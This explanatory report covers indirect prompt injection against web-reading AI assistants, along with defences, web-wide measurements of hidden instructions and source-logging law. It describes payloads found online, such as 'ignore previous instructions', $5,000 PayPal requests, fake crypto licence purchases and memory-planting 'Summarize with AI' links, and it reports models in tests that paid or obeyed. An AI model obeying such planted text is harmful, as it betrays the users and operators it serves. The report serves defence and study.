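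1. A planning model sees the employee's request but no web text. It writes a fixed plan: search for the supplier, extract the amount of any fine, and save it in the supplier's file.
2. A second model reads the web pages and extracts the amount. It has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions it reads.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of which values came from the web and checks each action against fixed rules. For example, a value from a web page may go into the file but may not choose the recipient of an email.

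With CaMeL, a hostile page could still supply a false amount, but it couldn't add a step that sends the file to someone else. CaMeL therefore protects against unwanted actions but does much less to prevent inaccurate answers.

Separating the planner from the part that reads web pages does not protect an agent if that part can still act on what it reads. Agent-E, one of the agents in the MUZZLE experiment, also had a planner and a separate part that used the browser. But the browser part could act on what it read, and the planner received only a report of whether each step had succeeded. Attackers fully achieved their aims in 7 of 15 runs against Agent-E, compared with 3 of 15 against an agent that used a single model for everything.

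A fixed plan is awkward for web research, where the next search often depends on what the last page contained. If the notice mentions an appeal, the assistant should look up the appeal, but the planner never saw the notice. Someone also has to write the rules for each kind of action. These drawbacks may help explain why, according to SC Media, no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the similar "Dual LLM" design.

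The simplest limit is to have the software ask for the user's approval before an agent sends or deletes anything or makes a payment. This works best for rare actions with obvious consequences. If the software asks about every page, people will soon approve without reading.

Asking users to watch for signs of an attack is a much weaker defence. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examined attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and found that whether an attack stays hidden depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. In the supplier case, the assistant could leak a contract and then report the fine correctly, and the employee would have no reason to be suspicious. Willison thinks it is unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to spot suspicious actions. The software should therefore ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it, and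 should display the recipient and the data itself, because a hijacked model could describe them falsely.

### Better models or fewer permissions

Researchers disagree about how far better models can solve the problem. Optimists point to the falling rates. In the browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% per attempt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and by July 2026 Opus 5 had reached zero in all 129 scenarios. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as putting the success rate at "~0" when the company combines the model's training with probes and Auto Mode, a setting in its coding tool. If that holds up, strict limits on permissions would make companies give up a lot of useful work to prevent something that almost never happens.

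The opposing argument starts from the fact that models cannot separate data from instructions. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be properly mitigated, and OpenAI said the same month that the problem may never be fully solved. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes the centre's view as close to the prevailing one among security researchers. Dziemian and colleagues, whose team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, found attacks that worked across many models and concluded that training needs support from the design of the system.

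The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Cherny's figure also depends on layers of defence added to the model. They differ on how much to trust a very low measured rate. A rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for mistakes that occur at random, but an attacker looks for the attempts that succeed and reuses them. A limit on permissions holds even against an attack nobody has thought of, provided the software enforces it correctly.

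Tests of complete products may give better evidence, because most developers' figures come from models without all their production safeguards. Gray Swan repeated its contest several times up to August 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for indirect attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

If the supplier assistant only reads public pages and answers questions, a recent model with ordinary safeguards is probably enough protection against hijacking, and the employee should worry more about pages with false information. If it can also read contracts and send messages, the operator should limit what it can do after reading the web, even with the best model available. The limit is worth some inconvenience because a leaked contract can't be recalled.

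## Manipulation found on the open web

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the hostile pages themselves. To judge the risk from the real web, an operator needs to know how many pages contain manipulative text, how often AI systems read them, and how often the text works. Researchers have made some progress in counting the pages and have tested some of the text in laboratories, but they have published very little about how often deployed assistants read such pages.

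### Counting the pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After a partly manual review, the researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

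That is about one page in 124,000. If a large company's assistants read a million pages a day, picked at random from the archive, they would open about eight such pages daily. The true number could be lower because search engines favour popular sites, and the researchers found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains. It could also be much higher, because an attacker can write a page to match a particular search.

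The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. They sorted the combined 15,387 by apparent purpose, and some instructions fall into several groups:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disrupt the AI system** | 8,894 | 58% | Reply with random numbers |
| **Protect content or personal data** | 4,093 | 27% | Do not train on this page |
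| **Expose bots** | 3,096 | 20% | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| **Unclear** | 2,632 | 17% | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| **Promote a page, product or person** | 1,521 | 10% | Give only a positive review |
| **Steal data** | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal the system prompt |

The promotional group matters most for the supplier question. It is fairly small and concentrated on a few sites. It includes 542 instructions to cite a page as a source, all found on two hosts. Nearly all of them seem to come from one site, where 540 pages described the site as the authoritative source. Across the whole collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

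Many people who put hidden text in web pages are defending their own content against AI companies' crawlers, so calling them attackers would be misleading. Hidden text can even help an AI system. Some projects on the code-sharing site GitHub use it to coordinate their own agents, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents? (2026)* treats these projects separately from attacks.

Google also scanned Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2–3 billion pages. It searched for common phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found many harmless pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some page authors wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Others promoted their businesses, tried to keep AI agents out, or told the agent to delete the user's files. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finishes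 loading.

Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no counts, so the percentage doesn't show how common the problem is. The rise could have been from 25 cases to 33, or from 2,500 to 3,300. An increase is plausible, but Google didn't say in its post whether it adjusted for differences in size between the archive's editions.

Neither team reports what share of cases were pranks. Khodayari and colleagues have no such category, although some of the requests for random numbers or a story are probably jokes. The closest figure comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 28.6% of its cases, the only aim was to make the AI system produce irrelevant output.

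These texts tend to stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive and found an instruction in 66% of the copies from a year before and 93% of those from three months before.

### Whether the text reaches a model, and what happens then

About half of the 15,387 instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but a browser doesn't display. A search tool that extracts only the page's text would normally drop them. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines, which may survive extraction. Only 30% were in ordinary page elements, and most of those were invisible to people.

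To see whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs:

| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain text** | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| **Snapshot of the page's visible structure** | 1.1% | 3.5% |
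| **HTML code** | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| **Full server response, including headers** | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. Across all four forms, the closed models followed them in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%). The researchers think plain text is riskier because it lacks the clues that a passage was hidden. The low rates for the longer forms are partly misleading because many of those runs failed when the page was too long for the model.

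The plain-text rate may be too low for a different reason. Some of the 100 instructions may have been in headers or comments, which the plain text wouldn't have included, so the model couldn't have followed them. In six runs, the model warned about the instruction but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

Very roughly, eight pages a day and a success rate of 0.6% would mean about one obeyed instruction every 20 days for the large company. Most of the instructions ask for something useless, such as random numbers. This is reassuring about the ordinary web of late 2025, but it is little help in judging the risk from an attacker who targets a particular company.

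### Cases reported by security companies

Three security companies published detailed cases in 2026. All three sell protection against such attacks, so their descriptions of the threat deserve some caution, but the pages they found are real.

Unit 42 describes an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The page's author used invisible text, encoded text, several languages and letters from other alphabets, apparently hoping that at least one attempt would work. These attempts are good evidence that a scammer expected an AI system to check the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

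Unit 42 lists 12 other cases and identifies 22 techniques overall. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended, so a one-line instruction for an AI system to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no system would follow it. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its cases. In the larger collection of Khodayari and colleagues, only 157 instructions (1%) contained harmful commands of this kind. Unit 42 doesn't give the counts behind its percentages, so it is hard to tell why the two figures differ.

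*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani and published by Forcepoint in April 2026, describes ten more pages. Two concern payments. One contains the same $5,000 PayPal request that Unit 42 had reported, and the other directs AI agents to a donation link on Stripe, a payment service. Sewani calls the PayPal text a weaponised payload meant for immediate execution, but reports no payment from either page.

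Some of the ten may be less sinister than Sewani's classifications suggest. Sewani classifies one as theft of a secret key, but its hidden text also tells the AI system not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the answer to a hacking puzzle, so the page may be part of a competition. Another instruction is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as a disguise but could also be a joke. Sewani sees signs of organised tools in the templates that several sites share, but according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

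Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, gives the strongest evidence of a real criminal campaign. Zscaler found a website posing as documentation for Python software called `requests-secure-v2`. The site used hidden text to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. It then displayed a fake key. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub projects, each pointing to a similar site. One of those sites, which sells running shoes, also appears in Unit 42's list from March.

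The author had filled the page with keywords, and it came first in a search for the software's name. But Zscaler describes the software as fake, so few other pages would compete for that name. An agent would also need some reason to search for it, such as coming across the GitHub project.

In a test with no real money, Zscaler gave 26 models a web browser and a payment tool with no spending limit. Four of them paid: two Llama 3 models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is no sign of a victim outside the test. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

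Zscaler's second case is closer to the supplier assistant, because the agent only has to read and answer. A fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the primary source for searches such as "Is DeBank safe?" None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler included the real one among the pages. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the real site was missing but other web sources were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source. An operator can provide similar protection by giving the assistant a list of official addresses for the regulators it may need to consult.

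### Buttons that plant a preference

Ordinary businesses also try to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding hidden instructions to the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button is a link to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Clicking it sends the assistant a prompt, contained in the link's address, to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this in its memory, the preference can affect later conversations.

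Microsoft researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads into your chatbot's memory*. One of the companies was a security provider. Free tools generate the links, so a marketing department needs almost no technical skill to do this. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

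Suppose the employee clicked such a button on the supplier's blog in March and in June asks about fines. The assistant may treat the supplier's own statements as especially reliable, and a reviewer who looked only at the June search results would miss the cause. The assistant also has more reason to obey this instruction than one on a web page, because it arrives as part of the user's own message.

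The 31 companies are evidence that businesses are trying this, but not of how often it works. Microsoft illustrated the attack with an invented website, which one assistant saved as a preferred source. The Decoder reports that success varies between assistants and has changed as developers added defences, and that Microsoft could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour. A saved preference is easy to check, unlike most of the web text in this section. Copilot users, for example, can view and delete saved memories in the settings.

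### Propaganda networks

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked to the network's articles. These links are good evidence that the network's pages reach AI search tools.

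The 33% figure is weaker evidence of the network's influence. NewsGuard chose claims the network was already promoting. It worded some prompts as if the claim were true, and in others it asked the chatbot to write an article based on the claim. A chatbot could have picked up the same claim from another website. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

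Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures later in 2025, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, often with a warning. These references mostly appeared when a question was so specific that reliable outlets had written little about it. They conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain the results better than a successful plan to manipulate AI systems.

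That conclusion fits the evidence better than the idea that propaganda has taken over AI answers in general. But people can also exploit gaps in coverage. For example, few reliable pages discuss a medium-sized supplier, so a few misleading ones could dominate the results.

### Tests by journalists

*The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search in December 2024, soon after its launch. The newspaper built a fake product page for a camera, gave ChatGPT the address and asked whether the camera was worth buying. With an ordinary version of the page, the answer was positive but mentioned drawbacks. When the page contained a hidden instruction to review the camera favourably, the answer was entirely positive, even if the page displayed bad reviews. Hidden praise without an instruction also affected the answer.

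OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times, so this result no longer describes the product. The test also didn't require ChatGPT to find the page by searching.

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a test by publishing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the ranking, but Claude did not. The article worked because nobody else had written about the subject. It contained no hidden text or instructions.

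Repeating Germain's question would be a poor test of whether the products have improved, because an assistant can now find his report and later coverage explaining that the ranking was a hoax. A fair test would need a new invented subject.

### What a search for known phrases misses

None of the web-wide counts would include Germain's article, because the researchers searched for phrases that it didn't contain. For the same reason, the counts would not include the planted Reddit comments that Zhang and colleagues tested, or a press release that leaves out a fine.

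A phrase search finds only obvious instructions. It can miss those that are written in other languages, placed inside images, encoded, or split across several page elements. It also misses cloaked pages, where an attacker sends Common Crawl's crawler a harmless version. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

In the data, 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task. This figure also depends partly on the search method, because many of the search phrases were commands to do that. Subtler instructions may be common but harder to find.

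Like a strict detector, a phrase search also flags harmless pages. For example, Unit 42's article about these attacks opens with an instruction telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

### Why confirmed victims are hard to find

None of the security companies' reports identifies an AI system outside a test that obeyed one of these web pages and caused a loss. This could mean that the attacks rarely work. It could also mean that nobody is in a position to notice, because the evidence is spread across several parties:

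| What an investigator has to establish | Who may have the evidence |
|---|---|
| The page contained the instruction on that day | The website's owner, or a public archive |
| The instruction reached the model | Whoever runs the search tool |
| It changed the answer or caused an action | Someone who can repeat the run with and without the page |
| Someone suffered a loss | The user, the employer or a bank |

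The website's owner can see that an AI company's program requested the page, but not what the model answered. The employee sees the answer, but not the hidden text. A security company that scans the web sees the hidden text but may never learn who read it. The operator could link the request, the text and the answer, but when it uses a developer's search tool, it often has no readable copy of the text the tool delivered.

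Payments are easier to trace than false answers. Ether transfers are public, so Zscaler could check the attacker's wallet and compare the amounts. If the employee's assistant wrongly reports that the supplier has never been fined, there is no transfer to look up. The company may discover the mistake months later and blame the model, even if the model was following instructions on a web page.

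## What the law requires, and what an adequate source log would contain

The main record-keeping rules that could apply to an AI assistant cover system events and business communications. None clearly requires a company to keep the web pages used to produce an answer, and other laws give it reasons to delete them.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An assistant that answers questions about suppliers is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the employer used it to look up job applicants on the web and rank them.

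*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It covers only events that help people identify risks and major changes or monitor the system in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, any input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

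It is unclear whether logs for non-biometric systems must include the text of web pages. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output, which seems to include the text of pages the system retrieves. But the only part of Article 12 that mentions input data applies to biometric systems. For an assistant that ranks job applicants, a list of searches and page requests might be enough. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The European Commission must issue guidelines on this part of the Act, which may settle the question.

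According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19 requires the "provider" to keep the logs for at least six months. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* describes a similar duty for the "deployer", the company that uses the system, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* gives the same six-month minimum. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so they don't require an employer to keep delivered text it never receives.

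These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone the three articles without changing them. They will apply to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to product safety components from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

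The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An operator could cite this requirement when asking a model developer for readable search text, though the developer could reply that Article 12 doesn't require it.

The AI Office, the EU body that supervises products that developers build on their own models, can also order a company to keep data the Office needs to check compliance. Such an order can't recover text that nobody saved.

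### Records at US securities firms

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4(b)(4) already requires broker-dealers, US firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep the business communications they send or receive for at least three years. Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* describes a $750,000 fine for the firm Benjamin Edwards for failing to supervise and preserve its employees' business text messages.

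Suppose a broker asks an AI assistant about the supplier, then emails a client that a regulator has fined the supplier €400,000. The firm has to keep the email. A chatbot's answer may also count as a communication, depending on who receives it, according to *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025). But the regulator's notice probably isn't a communication the firm received, because it is a public web page that nobody sent to the firm.

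The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The section suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which "may include" storing logs of both and tracking which model version they used and when. It doesn't mention retrieved web pages, although FINRA found that its members mostly use generative AI to summarise text and extract information. It also warns that an AI agent's many steps can make results hard to trace.

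Neither the SEC nor FINRA had adopted retention rules specifically for AI by August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Newer announcements don't seem to add any. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* describes plans to check firms' use of AI against their existing duties. Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210* covers a July 2026 proposal that would require firms to keep evidence that they supervise their communications, but mentions no duty to log an AI system's sources. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority has published examples of good and poor practice without setting prescriptive requirements, according to Dechert (2026).

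Broker-dealers may still need better records than these rules demand. When a material problem arises, including employee misconduct, a firm has to establish its root cause, its extent and any harm to customers, according to National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*. If the broker's €400,000 figure turned out to be wrong, the firm could show from its records what the broker asked, what the assistant answered and what the client received, but it might not be able to show where the figure came from.

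| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | What they should keep | Text of web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Articles 12 and 19** | Providers of high-risk systems | Event logs, for at least six months | Not clearly required |
| **AI Act, Article 26** | Companies that use those systems | The logs they control, for at least six months | Only if the logs contain it |
| **SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4)** | US broker-dealers | Business communications, for at least three years | Only if it is part of a communication |
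| **FINRA's 2026 report** | US broker-dealers | Suggested: prompts, outputs and model versions | Not mentioned |

### Reasons to keep less

A source log can contain personal data about employees and about people named on the saved pages. Twenty pages about a supplier might name its directors, former staff and customers who wrote reviews, most of whom have nothing to do with a fine.

EU data protection law requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase data about them, though the company can refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. An operator whose assistant isn't high-risk can't use the Act's logging duty to justify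 keeping the pages, so it needs another reason, such as documenting its supplier checks.

Deleting something from a log can be difficult because copies may remain in backups, search indexes and summaries. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a deletion request may reach only some of the places where the information is stored. They surveyed 435 works related to AI agents that keep information, including audit records, between tasks, and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or removing it.

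Confidentiality is another reason for caution, because a log puts a company's most sensitive questions in one place. Anyone who read every query about suppliers and possible acquisitions could learn a lot about the company's plans. Opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand the log, just as they can demand employees' business messages.

Copyright may also limit what a company can store, since the text of a web page is usually copyrighted. Whether the company may keep full copies as internal evidence depends on the country and on exceptions such as fair use in the US. The search provider's contract may add further restrictions. The company could reduce the legal risk by keeping only a short passage around each cited claim, but then a reviewer couldn't see what the assistant read and didn't cite.

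### An audit trail for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a continuous record of how an organisation selects, changes and uses a model. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and retrieval settings it had, and who approved them. This information is often spread across emails, configuration files and software tools.

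In this design, small programs called emitters record events as they happen, such as a new model version or a change in settings. People's decisions go into the same record, so an approval appears alongside the technical change it allowed. Every event has the same basic fields, including the time, the type of event, the person or program responsible, and the model it concerns. Auditors can then filter the events and build a timeline.

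Ojewale and colleagues also released a small software library that demonstrates the design. When someone uses a model, the library records how long the response took and a fingerprint of both the request and the response, with an optional short preview. A fingerprint is a code calculated from a text that can confirm whether a copy is genuine. Nobody can read the text from the fingerprint, which protects privacy but would leave the reviewer in the supplier case with very little to read. The basic format has no separate field for retrieved pages, though its free-form `details` field could hold them or point to a more restricted log.

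The library shows that developers can add an audit trail with few changes to their code, but not that auditors reach better conclusions with one. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that future studies examine how auditors use such records and whether keeping them changes people's behaviour.

### Connecting sources to answers

A list of events doesn't show how a page relates to an answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works related to this problem and represents an agent's run as a network. The points are pages, claims and steps, and the lines are relationships between them, such as a page supporting a claim or a search result leading to an action.

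Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence. Suppose the assistant finds an old news article about a €400,000 fine, looks for the regulator's notice because of it, and correctly reports €40,000 from the notice. The notice supports the answer, while the article only influenced the search. A record of only claims and their supporting pages would omit the article, and a record of every step would include it without showing which page supports the answer. When text from a page may have contributed to a claim but nobody has established that the page supports it, they call the connection a "candidate" link.

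One paper catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain from source to answer. It also found few reports of protection against tampering. An operator therefore can't easily compare how well products trace answers to their sources.

The survey may have missed relevant work because the researchers began with 15 publications and followed citations from there. They also classified the works without an independent check.

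### A log for the supplier answer

An adequate log for the employee's question would contain these records:

| Record | In the supplier case | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Question and answer** | Exact wording, time and a code for the employee | What the assistant told the employee |
| **Model and instructions** | Model version and system prompt | Which system to use in a repeat test |
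| **Search tool** | Provider, tool version, filters, and whether it used stored pages | Whether a setting could have hidden a page |
| **Queries** | Both queries, their times and any errors | Whether the assistant searched for the right company |
| **Result list** | All 20 addresses, titles and snippets, in order | What the assistant passed over |
| **Page requests** | 3 addresses, with the response and the age of any stored copy | Whether the notice loaded and how old it was |
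| **Delivered text** | The exact web text in the model's context | Whether any page contained "€400,000" |
| **Citation links** | The sentence about the fine, linked to a passage in the notice | Which passage to check |
| **Later actions** | The employee added the answer to the supplier's file, and the company ended the contract | Who relied on the answer |

The delivered text is the most important record because it shows what the model received. A snapshot of the whole page would help a reviewer find hidden text or see what the tool removed, but if the operator takes it separately, the website may serve a different version. An operator that can keep only one of the two should keep the delivered text.

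The log should also show where each record came from. The search software has a record of the addresses it requested, but a citation is usually the model's own statement about its source, so a reviewer should give the software's record more weight. If the developer's tool doesn't provide readable text, the log should record "text unavailable" instead of leaving the field blank, because a blank field could also mean the page was empty.

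Later actions are the hardest to record because they often happen in other systems. An employee may copy the answer into an email or mention it in a meeting. A reference number attached to each answer would help if the employee copies it too.

A hostile page is still dangerous after it is saved in the log, because an instruction hidden in it could reach an AI assistant that a reviewer asks to search the log. Ding and colleagues describe a similar danger in agents' memories, where planted text can take effect long after the original session. The reviewer should therefore use ordinary search software, or a model that can't send messages or change files.

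### Detecting later changes

Anyone who can edit the log could change €400,000 to €40,000 after the supplier complains. Ojewale and colleagues make such changes detectable with a hash chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

The hash function H turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint h_i depends on the current record and the previous fingerprint, h_(i−1), so changing one record changes its fingerprint and all later ones.

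A simplified function shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new record, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 1, the chain looks like this:

| Record | Original value | Fingerprint | Altered value | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Results returned** | 20 | 027 | 20 | 027 |
| **Fine in thousands of euros** | 400 | 589 | 40 | 229 |
| **Pages cited** | 2 | 125 | 2 | 605 |

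An auditor who recalculates the altered chain gets 229 where the log has 589, so the change is in the second record. A forger could easily cheat this simple function by also changing the number of pages cited from 2 to 522, which would make the final fingerprint 125 again. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every fingerprint after the change, and the new chain will look valid. Deleting the most recent records also leaves a valid but shorter chain. To detect either kind of tampering, the auditor needs a fingerprint that the forger couldn't alter. The operator can provide one by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside timestamping service, an option that Ojewale and colleagues mention.

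The chain can't show that a record was complete or accurate when the software made it. If the software failed to record one of the three pages, the chain has no visible gap. If it recorded the wrong amount, the chain preserves the mistake.

Deleting personal data from a chained record would make the record fail the check. An operator can avoid this by storing the page text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. The operator can then delete the text and still verify the rest of the log. Someone could still identify a short deleted text, such as a name, by guessing it and comparing fingerprints. The operator can make this impractical by adding random characters to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting them with the text.

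### How much space the log needs

Suppose a company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and the operator saves 50 kilobytes of text from each of 20 pages per answer:

10,000 × 20 × 50 kilobytes = 10,000,000 kilobytes, or 10 gigabytes a day

That is about 11 terabytes over three years, before compression, which would fit on one large hard drive. The operator could reduce the total by storing only one copy of a page that many answers used. If every answer resembled the supplier case, with 3 opened pages and 20 snippets of 0.6 kilobytes each, the log would need only 162 kilobytes per answer, or 1.6 gigabytes a day for all 10,000.

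Full snapshots with images need much more space. At 2 megabytes per page and 20 pages per answer, 10,000 answers a day would take up 400 gigabytes.

If the log stores only text, staff time probably costs more than storage, because staff have to control access, handle deletion requests and search the log after a complaint. Ojewale and colleagues expect large systems to produce millions of records, so auditors will also need software to filter and summarise them.

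### Checking answers and finding affected employees

The clearest benefit of a source log is that a reviewer can check an old answer against the text delivered to the model, even if the log can't prove that the model used it. This benefit follows from having the text, but it is still unknown how much time reviewers would save or how many more mistakes they would find.

A log could also help a company find everyone whose assistant read a hostile page. If a security team discovers such a page, it could search the log for the address and contact the employees concerned. It should also search for the page's wording, because attackers often put the same text on several sites and a search by fingerprint would find only exact copies.

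This works only if the log covers everyone, including employees who asked trivial questions. The search would also list people whose assistants received the page, most of whom may have had good answers. The benefit is plausible, but neither Ojewale and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a company using a log this way.

Correcting an error would work much like a product recall. If the regulator changed the fine in its notice, the company could find every answer based on the old version and tell the employees who received them. But the wrong figure might also be in reports, emails and the assistant's own memory. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override newer evidence, so correcting the original answer may not be enough. To find all the copies, the company would need good records of later actions, which it is less likely to have than other records.

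### Assigning responsibility

A log can often narrow down where a mistake began:

| What the log shows | Likely origin of the mistake |
|---|---|
| The notice's delivered text contained €400,000 | The regulator's page, or an old copy of it |
| Every page gave €40,000, but the answer gave €400,000 | The model |
| The tool cut off the sentence with the final amount | The tool or the operator's settings |
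| The answer gave €40,000, but the supplier's file says €400,000 | The employee, or whoever updated the file |

This is useful in a dispute with a vendor because it gives both sides the same facts. But the person or company that made the original mistake isn't always the one responsible for the harm. For example, an operator may have known that its tool often cuts off sentences, and a manager may have ended the contract without reading the notice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes, and that responsibility remains a matter of judgement.

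*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that, for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs don't capture. In the supplier case, the log might show that the employee never clicked the link to the notice, but not that a manager had told staff the assistant was reliable enough to use without checking.

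Recording more of what people do would help with this, but it would also make the log much more intrusive.

### The case against detailed logs

A complete source log is a detailed record of what employees want to know. Someone may ask the company's assistant about an illness, a trade union or a job elsewhere, and the pages it reads can reveal even more than the question. Managers could use the log to monitor staff, although it is meant for checking answers. Ojewale and colleagues warn against this and also recommend recording who opens the log.

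The AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before deploying a high-risk system, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. That duty would usually not apply to an ordinary AI research assistant.

Detailed logging could also make a company's records less complete, because employees who feel watched may put sensitive questions to a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, where the company has no record of them. None of the work on audit trails measures how often this happens, but it is an obvious risk.

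Another objection is that logs create false assurance. A company may treat the existence of a log as proof that someone checks the answers, when nobody has opened it for months. A valid hash chain could make this worse if people assume that an unchanged log is a correct one. IAPP notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records. An annual test would help, such as asking a reviewer to find the source text for 20 old answers picked at random.

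These objections rule out keeping everything about everyone for years, but they are weaker against a log that keeps each record only as long as its use requires. For example, an operator could keep queries, addresses and fingerprints for six months, which would be long enough to trace most hostile pages. It could delete the delivered text after 30 days unless someone used the answer for an important decision.

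In the supplier case, the company's purchasing software could automatically save the full record when someone ends a contract, so the text would still be there when the supplier complained. The employee should also be able to save it earlier, because the text would already be gone if the company took more than 30 days to decide.
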